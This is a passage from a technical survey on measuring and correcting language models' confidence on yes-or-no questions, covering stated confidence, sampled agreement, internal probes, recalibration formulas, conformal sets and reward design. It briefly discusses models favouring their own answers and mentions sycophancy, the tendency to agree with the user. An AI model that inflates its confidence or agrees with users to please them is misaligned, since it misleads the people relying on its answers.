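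Such a gap can arise even when stated confidence is a genuine estimate of the chance of being right. If the model withholds every answer below 60%, its stated confidence will perfectly predict whether it gives an answer, with an AUROC of 1. It will be worse at predicting whether the answer is correct, because some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 50% are right.

To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed from their stated confidence everything that the token probability could predict. If the innocent explanation were right, only noise would remain. The remainder still predicted the choice in all eight comparisons, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it did not predict the truth, at 0.49. The argument assumes that the token probability captures most of the information available to the model, which is plausible when the answer is a single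 letter and less so after long reasoning. Kumaran found a gap of about the same size in four reasoning models, but he could not rule out the innocent explanation as clearly.

None of his questions were yes-or-no, so the size of the gap for such questions is unknown. But the argument doesn't depend on the number of options. If it is right, a "yes" with a stated confidence of 95% is a good sign that the model will stick to "yes", but a weaker sign that "yes" is true.

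### Models favour their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn than when the same answer appears in the user's turn. This is what we would expect if stated confidence is partly a matter of standing by an answer. They found the same effect with P(True), but it was smaller. Across the same six open-weight models, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average for answers in the model's own turn. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points with percentages and 22 points with phrases.

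The models' confidences in the four options of each question also added up to more than 100% on average, even though only one option can be right. The models rated each option separately, and depending on the method, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The same check is easy to run on a yes-or-no question. A program can ask how likely "yes" is to be right in one conversation and how likely "no" is in another. If the two numbers add up to 150%, at least one of them is too high.

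This bias probably inflated the HaluEval results above, because the prompt that Michael and colleagues used told the model that it had given the supplied answer itself. Presenting the answer as the user's, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest for P(True), also improved the calibration of stated confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

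### Signals inside the model

A model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still have a better estimate in its internal state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to find the direction in that space that best predicts how often the model gets a question right, and another to find the direction that best predicts its stated confidence.

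In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's readings had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of right answers, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two directions were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04. Kumaran found much the same in Gemma 4. A probe of the model's internal state just after an answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later send the answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. The cosine similarity of those two directions was −0.01.

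The two signals can still be correlated if a model's internal states tend to vary along both directions together, so right angles do not prove that they are independent. Stated confidence does carry some information about accuracy. The interventions are stronger evidence of independence. When Miao and Ungar pushed the internal state of Mistral-7B from one extreme of the confidence direction to the other, its average stated confidence on maths problems rose from 23% to 99%. The prompt asked only for a confidence, so the model was not solving the problems. Kumaran removed any overlap with the token probability from a direction, then pushed Gemma 4 along it toward low confidence, and the model withheld more of its answers.

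Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking for confidence. When the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the two directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. This suggests asking for confidence in a separate request. But the larger reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested did well on LifeEval when they gave the answer and confidence in one reply, so the advice may apply only to small models.

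A developer who has the model's weights, unlike someone who gets only text from a commercial service, can also use the internal signal directly. Miao and Ungar read the accuracy estimate from one direction and pushed the stated confidence to match it, which reduced the calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its original value.

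## Counting how often repeated answers agree

A model's stated confidence may mostly show whether it will stand by its answer. Sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree, avoids this problem because it is calculated from the model's answers rather than from what the model says about itself.

The method needs only text, so it works with services that hide token probabilities. It also works after written reasoning, when the probability of the last word is a poor measure of confidence. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each open-ended maths or factual question. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but many chat models were overconfident.

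### The interval around 17 out of 20

The program sends the same prompt n times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero, and reads "yes" or "no" from each reply. If 17 of 20 replies are "yes", the share is 0.85, but another 20 replies might contain 14 or 19. The Wilson interval shows which long-run shares fit the count. For an observed share s, its ends are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

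where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 17 out of 20, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.95. Even 20 out of 20 gives an interval from 0.84 to 1.

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many answers. When the share of answers that agree is 0.85, about 200 answers give an interval of 0.79–0.89, and about 1,200 give an interval of 0.83–0.87.

Token use grows in proportion to the number of answers sampled. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that four answers use four times as many tokens as one, while adding a stated confidence to a single answer uses 1.7 times as many and reading the token probability uses no extra tokens. Two hundred answers would therefore use about 200 times as many tokens as one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*,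 simulated a rule that reduces the number of answers by stopping once they show a consensus. It used 20 answers per question on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong no more often.

Counting only a few answers also exaggerates agreement. If a model is equally likely to say "yes" and "no", the more common answer gets an average share of 1 with one answer, 0.69 with four and 0.59 with twenty. The share of "yes" doesn't have this bias. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also avoids it, by setting one answer aside and counting how many of the others match it.

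Sampling more answers does not always improve calibration. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues varied the number of answers from 1 to 13. Calibration on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA improved with more answers, but on a set of business ethics questions it was generally best with about four. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), most models had their lowest ECE at ten runs, and the models tended to become overconfident with more. Extra answers bring the observed share of "yes" closer to the model's long-run share, which may be far from the chance that "yes" is right.

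### What repetition adds to the token probability

Suppose the model answers with one word and no reasoning, and its two-way probability of "yes" is p. At temperature 1, each reply is an independent draw that comes out "yes" with probability p. The share of "yes" in n replies therefore has an average of p and a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 0.08 for p = 0.85 and n = 20. The model had already computed p exactly for the first reply, so the other 19 only help a user who cannot see it. The count also inherits any yes-bias or overconfidence in the token probability, and it loses detail near the top. A "yes" with a probability of 0.99 wins all 20 replies 82% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9999 almost always does.

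Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so at any temperature other than 1 the share settles on a different number. Multiplying the log-odds of the observed share by T corrects for this, but only if the service actually applied the temperature setting, which was rare in Suzuki's test.

Written reasoning changes the situation. The probability that a run ends in "yes" is now

P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes | r),

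where the sum covers every reasoning text r that the model might write. The token probability from a single run covers only one of these texts, while the share of "yes" in many runs estimates the whole sum. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) describes majority voting in the same way, as averaging over lines of reasoning.

Merdjanovska and colleagues' results partly support this. They tested Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks with 2 to 10 possible labels. Without reasoning, the token probability had a higher AUROC than agreement among four answers (0.623 against 0.573). With reasoning, the AUROC of the token probability fell to 0.529, close to guessing, and that of agreement rose to 0.622. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning did not improve the AUROC of agreement, which went from 0.579 to 0.569.

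After reasoning, the rate of agreement can also be too low as a confidence in the most common answer. Suppose that on every question a model reaches the right answer in 70% of its runs. Then 0.7 is the correct confidence for a single answer, but it is far too low for the majority answer over many runs, which is almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern when base models reasoned through school maths problems. The most common answer was nearly always right, although many runs disagreed with it.

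For reasoning models, adding a stated confidence helps more than adding runs. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. The combined score averages the agreement and the stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC.

| Subjects | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
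|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs with the combined score beat eight runs with either signal alone. Needing fewer runs matters because a reasoning model produces a long text on each one, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run.

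The gain is probably smaller for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers to such a question always match. Suppose each run is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. If two runs agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 69% of the time. If they agree on a question with ten options, and the wrong answers are spread evenly, they are right 95% of the time.

### Grouping answers by meaning

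Open-ended questions need an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a widely used method, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

With "yes" and "no" there are at most two groups. If a share s of the answers is "yes", the entropy is

−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

This is highest at s = 0.5 and falls steadily toward either end. It therefore ranks questions in the same order as the share of the more common answer and has the same AUROC. Some methods count only the groups, which is worse than counting the answers in each group, because votes of 19 to 1 and 10 to 10 both produce two groups. *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) points out a similar limit for multiple-choice questions, where the options cap the number of groups.

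### The same mistake every time

The main weakness of sampled confidence is that a model can make the same mistake in every answer. If all 20 answers are wrong, the wrong answer gets a confidence of 1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, measured this on yes-or-no questions with the models of the time. They asked 500 questions about whether a number was prime and 500 about whether a given state had ever had a senator who attended a given college. The right answer was always "yes" for the numbers and "no" for the senators. They compared the wrong answer to each question with ten sampled answers, and counted it as caught if most of the ten contradicted it.

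| Model | Wrong answers caught: primes | Wrong answers caught: senators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 18% |

Although GPT-4 was the stronger model, repeating a question exposed fewer of its wrong answers. When asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", one model kept saying no and giving false factors such as 7 and 13, but it answered "yes" to "Is the number 3691 prime?" Asking ten reworded versions instead of repeating the same question caught 93% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers about primes. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that said "yes" to any reworded question would have done just as well.

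Larger models do not seem to make fewer errors of this consistent kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models short-answer science and trivia questions and looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of these consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for separating right answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for separating them from consistent ones. This is almost true by definition, since a consistent error has no spread to measure. P(True) did somewhat better on the consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

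Consistent errors can be very common on hard questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers from models of the GPT-4.1 family to maths problems and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of 39% when it answered directly and 28% when it reasoned first. In a small check of newer models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, the rate was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates would be lower on easier questions, and none of them come from yes-or-no questions.

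A second model can catch some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. In Ding's results, however, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14, about twice as many as expected by chance. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so a second model helps only if it tends to be wrong on different questions.

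### Three possible values

Four answers to a yes-or-no question can produce only three levels of agreement (0.5, 0.75 and 1), while twenty answers can produce eleven. Merdjanovska and colleagues showed that having few possible levels can make sampled confidence look much better than it is.

Their measure is based on a program that rejects its least confident answers. A curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the program rejects more, and a larger area under the curve is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 once the program has rejected every answer.

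Suppose 80% of answers are unanimous and 75% of those are right. The program can reject the other 20%, but it then has no way to choose among the unanimous answers. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from 75% accuracy at that point to the perfect score at the end of the curve, so halfway along it shows an accuracy of 87.5%, which no threshold can achieve. Stepwise interpolation keeps the curve flat until the next real threshold.

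The choice moved sampled confidence from first place to last. These are the average areas for Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, on the four sorting tasks.

| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, average of four | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

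Only one of the tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, has two possible answers. The same problem can arise on any yes-or-no test where most votes are unanimous.

Stated confidence also suffers from ties, and here Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy. When a model writes "95", it has also given probabilities to other digits. Their method replaces each written digit with its average under those probabilities:

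confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d).

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, the confidence is 88 + 4.5, or 92.5%. Calculating confidence this way raised the number of distinct values on the film reviews from 8 to 630. To reach an accuracy of 98%, the program had to reject 28% of the answers instead of 40%. The average stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, a slightly larger gain than from averaging four stated confidences, which takes four times as much computation.

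The remedy barely changed calibration, with an ECE of 0.234 against 0.235. It also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only text, where sampling is most attractive.

### Teaching a model to state the count

Training could in principle make repeated sampling unnecessary by teaching a model to state in one reply what ten replies would have shown. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that target.

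The preregistered version trained the model only on the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new trivia questions, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Nearly all the training examples had high confidence targets, so the training didn't teach the model when to state low confidence.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not planned in advance. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. This follows from the targets, since the model had got 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and those at 5% were right 22% of the time, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still only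 50%.

These targets counted right answers, which requires an answer key, so they were not sampled confidence in the strict sense. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement was 100% but its target was 5%. Training on agreement alone would have taught the model to state high confidence in those errors.

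## Correcting the numbers with labelled questions

Recalibration also needs questions with known answers, but it does not change the model. Its advocates treat token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between answers only as inputs to a formula. They hold that the result is reliable because someone has checked it against known answers.

The case for this view is that nothing ties a raw score to the truth. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model learns from text how confident people sound, which is a poor guide to how often they are right, so calibration has to come from outside. (All three are affiliated with a company that makes a rival kind of model.) Test results support them on this point. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*,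 Shen (2026) tested eleven open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. A stated "90%" was therefore a poor guide to accuracy until someone compared it with the right answers. A formula fitted to 200 labelled questions lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 cases, and in the worst case it fell from 0.687 to 0.030.

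The argument also applies when the raw scores are already good. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on true-or-false questions, but finding that out required labelled questions, and anyone who has those can fit a formula with almost no extra effort.

### Multiplying and shifting

The two simplest formulas work on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a number a and adds a number b:

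temperature scaling: new log-odds = log-odds / T
Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × log-odds + b

A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing the log-odds by T = 2.5, the value that largely corrected a tuned model's calibration in 2022, gives 1.18, or a probability of 0.76. Platt scaling with a = 0.4 multiplies the log-odds by 0.4, which has the same effect, and a shift of b = −0.5 then lowers them to 0.68 and the probability to 0.66. A program usually finds a and b by searching for the values that give the best logarithmic score on the labelled questions.

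Temperature scaling can't remove a yes-bias. It leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged at any T, and it moves equally confident "yes" and "no" answers toward or away from 0.5 by the same amount. The yes-biased model in the first section gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 on 50 questions where the true share was 0.7, and 0.2 on another 50 where it was 0.1. Its confidence of 0.8 already matched its overall accuracy, so the best-fitting temperature is 1, which changes nothing. Platt scaling with a = 1.10 and b = −0.68 turns 0.8 and 0.2 into the true shares, 0.7 and 0.1.

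This works only if the program fits the formula to the probability of "yes" and the true answers. If it instead uses the confidence in the chosen answer and whether that answer was right, the shift moves confidence in "yes" and "no" answers in the same direction, and the yes-bias remains. Shifting the probability of "yes" can also reverse an answer. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.5, a "yes" at 0.60 drops to 0.42, so "no" becomes the more likely answer.

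Shen proves that if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but fewer than half of its answers are right, no temperature can bring the ECE below the difference between 0.5 and its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060. Models are rarely right on fewer than half of all yes-or-no questions, but a model with a strong bias towards "yes" can easily be wrong on most of its "yes" answers.

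The numbers a and b have to come from data on the model in question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten leading models in 1.35 million trials and found widespread biases related to the form of the answer, which differed in kind from model to model. A shift that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another. Language models also tend to give forecasts that are too close to 0.5. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried to correct this by multiplying all the log-odds by √3, a value taken from earlier work and not fitted to these forecasts. This made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154.

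### Fitting steps instead of a curve

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of "yes". It sorts the labelled questions by score, assigns 1 to each true "yes" and 0 to each true "no", and averages neighbouring values wherever they decrease as the score rises.

| Probability of "yes" | True answer | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | no | 0 | 0 |
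| 0.70 | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The result is a step function that can approximate any rising curve, but it overfits small samples. Here it raises 0.90 to 1 based on only two questions. If an answer with a probability of 1 is wrong, the logarithmic score is infinite.

Venn–Abers prediction is a more cautious version. For each new question, the program adds the question to the labelled set twice, once as a "no" and once as a "yes", and runs isotonic regression both times. Suppose that the new question has a score of 0.92. Labelled "no", it follows a "yes" at 0.90, so the two average out at 0.5. Labelled "yes", it gets 1. The two results, p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 1, are a lower and an upper probability, and the wide gap between them reflects how little five questions can establish. A standard formula combines them into one number:

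p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

With thousands of labelled questions, adding one more changes little, so the two probabilities are nearly equal. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the method guarantees that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell which one without knowing the answer.

### Venn–Abers prediction on BoolQ

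Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, tested the method on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. They gave Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, a Wikipedia passage and a question, such as whether Air Force One travels with a fighter escort, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. They used about 2,500 labelled questions for the correction and tested it on another 10,156. Their ECE compares the probability of "yes" with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", so a bias towards "yes" shows up as error.

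Venn–Abers prediction gave a low ECE at almost every temperature tested, both for tokens with a leading space and for those without. Temperature scaling was erratic. For tokens with a leading space, the best temperature was about 1.8 with probabilities over the whole vocabulary and about 33 with the two-way probability. For tokens without the space, no temperature calibrated the whole-vocabulary probabilities. Venn–Abers prediction is stable for the two-way probability because it relies on isotonic regression, which uses only the order of the scores, and temperature doesn't change that order.

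Giovannotti had earlier used the method on four older models trained specifically to classify text. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) reports that it lowered their ECE on BoolQ from 0.07–0.13 to about 0.03.

These results are good evidence that labelled questions can correct yes-or-no probabilities, and that temperature scaling alone may not. Giovannotti and Gammerman left out Platt scaling, which also has a shift and is much simpler, so the results don't show that Venn–Abers prediction is necessary.

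Broader comparisons of the methods disagree about Platt scaling, and none includes language models. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tables of data. On two-class problems, Platt scaling of the log-odds was among the three best methods, and smooth formulas beat stepped ones. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found that Venn–Abers prediction reduced the logarithmic score by 14% on average and Platt scaling by 10%, but Platt scaling helped in only half of the cases. Correction often made their strongest models worse, possibly in part because they withheld labelled data from training to fit the correction. This is not a concern with a language model that has already been trained. The input to Platt scaling also matters. On one set of problems in *CalArena*, applying it to the probabilities instead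 of the log-odds gave worse results than no correction.

### A model that was nearly always above 0.99

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested how much a correction can help an extremely overconfident model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 2,816 four-option medical questions in English. On 68.9% of them, it gave the letter of its answer a probability above 0.99, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Fitting a single temperature of about 8.7 lowered the ECE from 0.388 to 0.068.

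For a two-option question, that temperature turns 0.99 into 0.63 and 0.9999 into 0.74. The correction was useful because such tiny differences in the raw probabilities carried information. In one split of the data, the group with the highest corrected confidence averaged 0.83 and was right 92% of the time. On the fifth of questions where Qwen's probabilities most clearly favoured one option, its error rate was 10%, compared with 44% overall. Much of the information therefore survived in this model at least, although Müller and colleagues argued that no formula can restore it once a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option.

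In the same study, temperature scaling achieved very little for Jais, a model built for Arabic. Jais had an ECE of only 0.042 after scaling, but its AUROC was 0.60 on the English questions and 0.58 on 4,927 Arabic ones. Its corrected confidence was close to its overall share of right answers on almost every question. Jais also chose option C on 60% of the Arabic questions, though C was right on only 24%. This is the multiple-choice counterpart of a yes-bias, and temperature scaling did not remove it.

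### Why a correction does not improve the ranking

Temperature scaling with a positive T and Platt scaling with a positive a both keep answers in the same order of confidence, so they can't change AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to 5.

Corrected confidence can therefore have a low ECE but not help find mistakes. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of Shen's science questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.051, but its AUROC was 0.509. Berta and colleagues similarly note that any correction that uses only the model's output can lose information about which answers are right but can't add any. They therefore judge corrections by the Brier score, which gets worse when information is lost.

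With yes-or-no answers, a correction can avoid this limit by taking into account which answer the model gave. In the yes-bias example above, all 100 answers had a confidence of 0.8, so AUROC was 0.5. After Platt scaling of the probability of "yes", the "yes" answers have a confidence of 0.7 and the "no" answers 0.9, and AUROC rises to 0.66. The scaling keeps the questions in the same order by probability of "yes" but changes the order of the answers by confidence.

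The type of question can help in the same way. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a decision model, on 1,065 artificial items, mostly customer support messages and similar texts. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using a separate temperature for each type cut the average ECE across types from 0.143 to 0.073. It also lowered the confidence of many twelve-option answers below that of answers more likely to be right, so a cut-off aimed at 10% errors accepted 46% of all answers instead of 7%.

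### Yes, no, both or neither

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be "yes", "no", both or neither.

For each of m labelled questions, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a larger value means a worse mistake. It sorts these values from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, it takes the value at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up, and calls it q. For a new question, it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

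With 99 labelled questions, q is the 90th value. If q is 0.70, the program keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.30. A question with "yes" at 0.85 then gets only "yes", and one with "yes" at 0.60 gets both answers. If the model is better and q is 0.35, the cutoff rises to 0.65, and the question with "yes" at 0.60 gets neither answer.

A single threshold never gives both answers to some questions and neither answer to others. If q is above 0.5, doubtful questions get both answers, and if it is below 0.5, they get neither. The second case arises when the model's accuracy is already above the 90% target, so the program can drop some answers and still reach it. "Neither" always counts as a miss and doesn't mean that the question has no answer. A user who wants fewer "neither" results can set a higher target.

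The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the labelled and new questions come from the same source. But it is an average over all questions. A set with both answers is always right and says nothing, and it counts toward the 90%. If 40% of the questions get both answers and the rest get one, the single answers need to be right only 83% of the time:

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.90.

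Mariya's results on multiple-choice questions show the same effect. In all 24 tests, the sets contained the right answer within 0.6 percentage points of the intended rate. At a target of 90%, however, Qwen's sets for the English questions contained 63% of the options on average, and sets with a single option were right 84% to 87% of the time. How often the sets contained the right answer also varied by medical subject, from 81% in microbiology to 96%, so someone who asks only about microbiology would not get the intended 90%.

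### How many labels

Fitting a formula takes few labels. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling needed about 10 labelled items for each type of question, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80 to reach a similarly low ECE. With 320, Platt scaling performed best. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because a language model supplied the labels and only 25 of the items were yes-or-no questions. But the order of the three methods makes sense, because fitting a more flexible formula means estimating more values from the labels.

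*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements from 50 labels on maths problems. The models needed more labels on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that is right 95% of the time will make only about two or three mistakes on 50 labelled questions, which is too few to learn much from, and the same is true of a yes-or-no model that is nearly always right.

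Checking the corrected number takes many more labels than fitting it. Twenty labels may be enough to choose a and b, but confirming that answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, to within five percentage points, takes about 250 labelled answers near that confidence. High conformal targets need even more. For a target of 99.9%, the position 0.999 × (m + 1) is past the end of the list unless m is at least 999. With fewer labels, the program has to return both answers to every question.

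### When the questions change

A correction is specific to a model and a kind of question. Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling to P(True), which is itself a yes-or-no judgement, for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the school maths problems in GSM8K and to a harder version, GSMHard.

| Problems | Answers right | Fitted a | Fitted b | A P(True) of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
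| GSMHard | 35% | 0.57 | −1.74 | 0.38 |

The multiplier is almost the same for both sets, but the shift is very different and seems to depend mostly on how hard the questions are. The shift lets Platt scaling remove a yes-bias, but it is also the part most likely to be wrong on new questions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Language models judged whether answers were correct and stated a probability. The questions came from eight sources, including BoolQ and StrategyQA, and the researchers fitted a correction on one source and tested it on another. The results cover eight small models and 448 such transfers.

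| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from other questions | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from other questions | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from other questions | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature from 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% |

A correction using sixteen labels of the right kind worked better than any correction borrowed from another source. The improvements look larger than they are because the uncorrected Brier score was so poor, at 0.414. The best correction lowered it to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time.

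Corrections fitted to other questions may do more harm to better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted to other questions worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 new labels improved it by 0.052 and never made it worse. Afrin and Shihab treat this pattern as suggestive because they tested only one leading model, with 24 test questions from each source.

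For yes-or-no questions, a change in the share whose correct answer is "yes" is enough to make a correction inaccurate. Suppose that the correct answer is "yes" for half of the labelled questions but only 10% of the questions in use, and nothing else has changed. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "yes" should then fall by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, so a correct confidence of 0.90 in "yes" should drop to 0.50. A developer who knows the new share can make this adjustment without labels. Afrin and Shihab also tried a method that estimates the new share from the model's scores alone. It made the Brier score worse in 49% of transfers, probably because other things had changed besides the share.

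They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new questions without labels. If all the new questions look alike and get the same score, the answers could be right a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. The unlabelled data is identical in both cases, so any method must return the same number for both, and that number is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A handful of labels would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

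## Training models to give calibrated probabilities

Training changes the model, so unlike recalibration, it can add information about which answers are right. Some researchers reward a text-generating model for stating its confidence accurately, while others train a decision model that returns only probabilities.

### Points for right answers only

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program awards 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that earned points.

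When training gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score. "Yes, 55% sure" and "Yes, 100% sure" earn the same, so nothing in the training keeps the number accurate. The model also gains nothing by admitting ignorance, since "I don't know" earns 0, while guessing at random on a yes-or-no question earns half a point on average.

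*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on short-answer questions. The model got 63% of the test questions right, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores if it always stated 100% confidence, because its error would be 1 on the 37% of answers that are wrong and 0 on the rest.

### Subtracting the squared error

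Damani and colleagues proposed a reward that also depends on the stated confidence, q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (q − z)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The first term is worth p on average. The average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any Brier score, so the expected reward is

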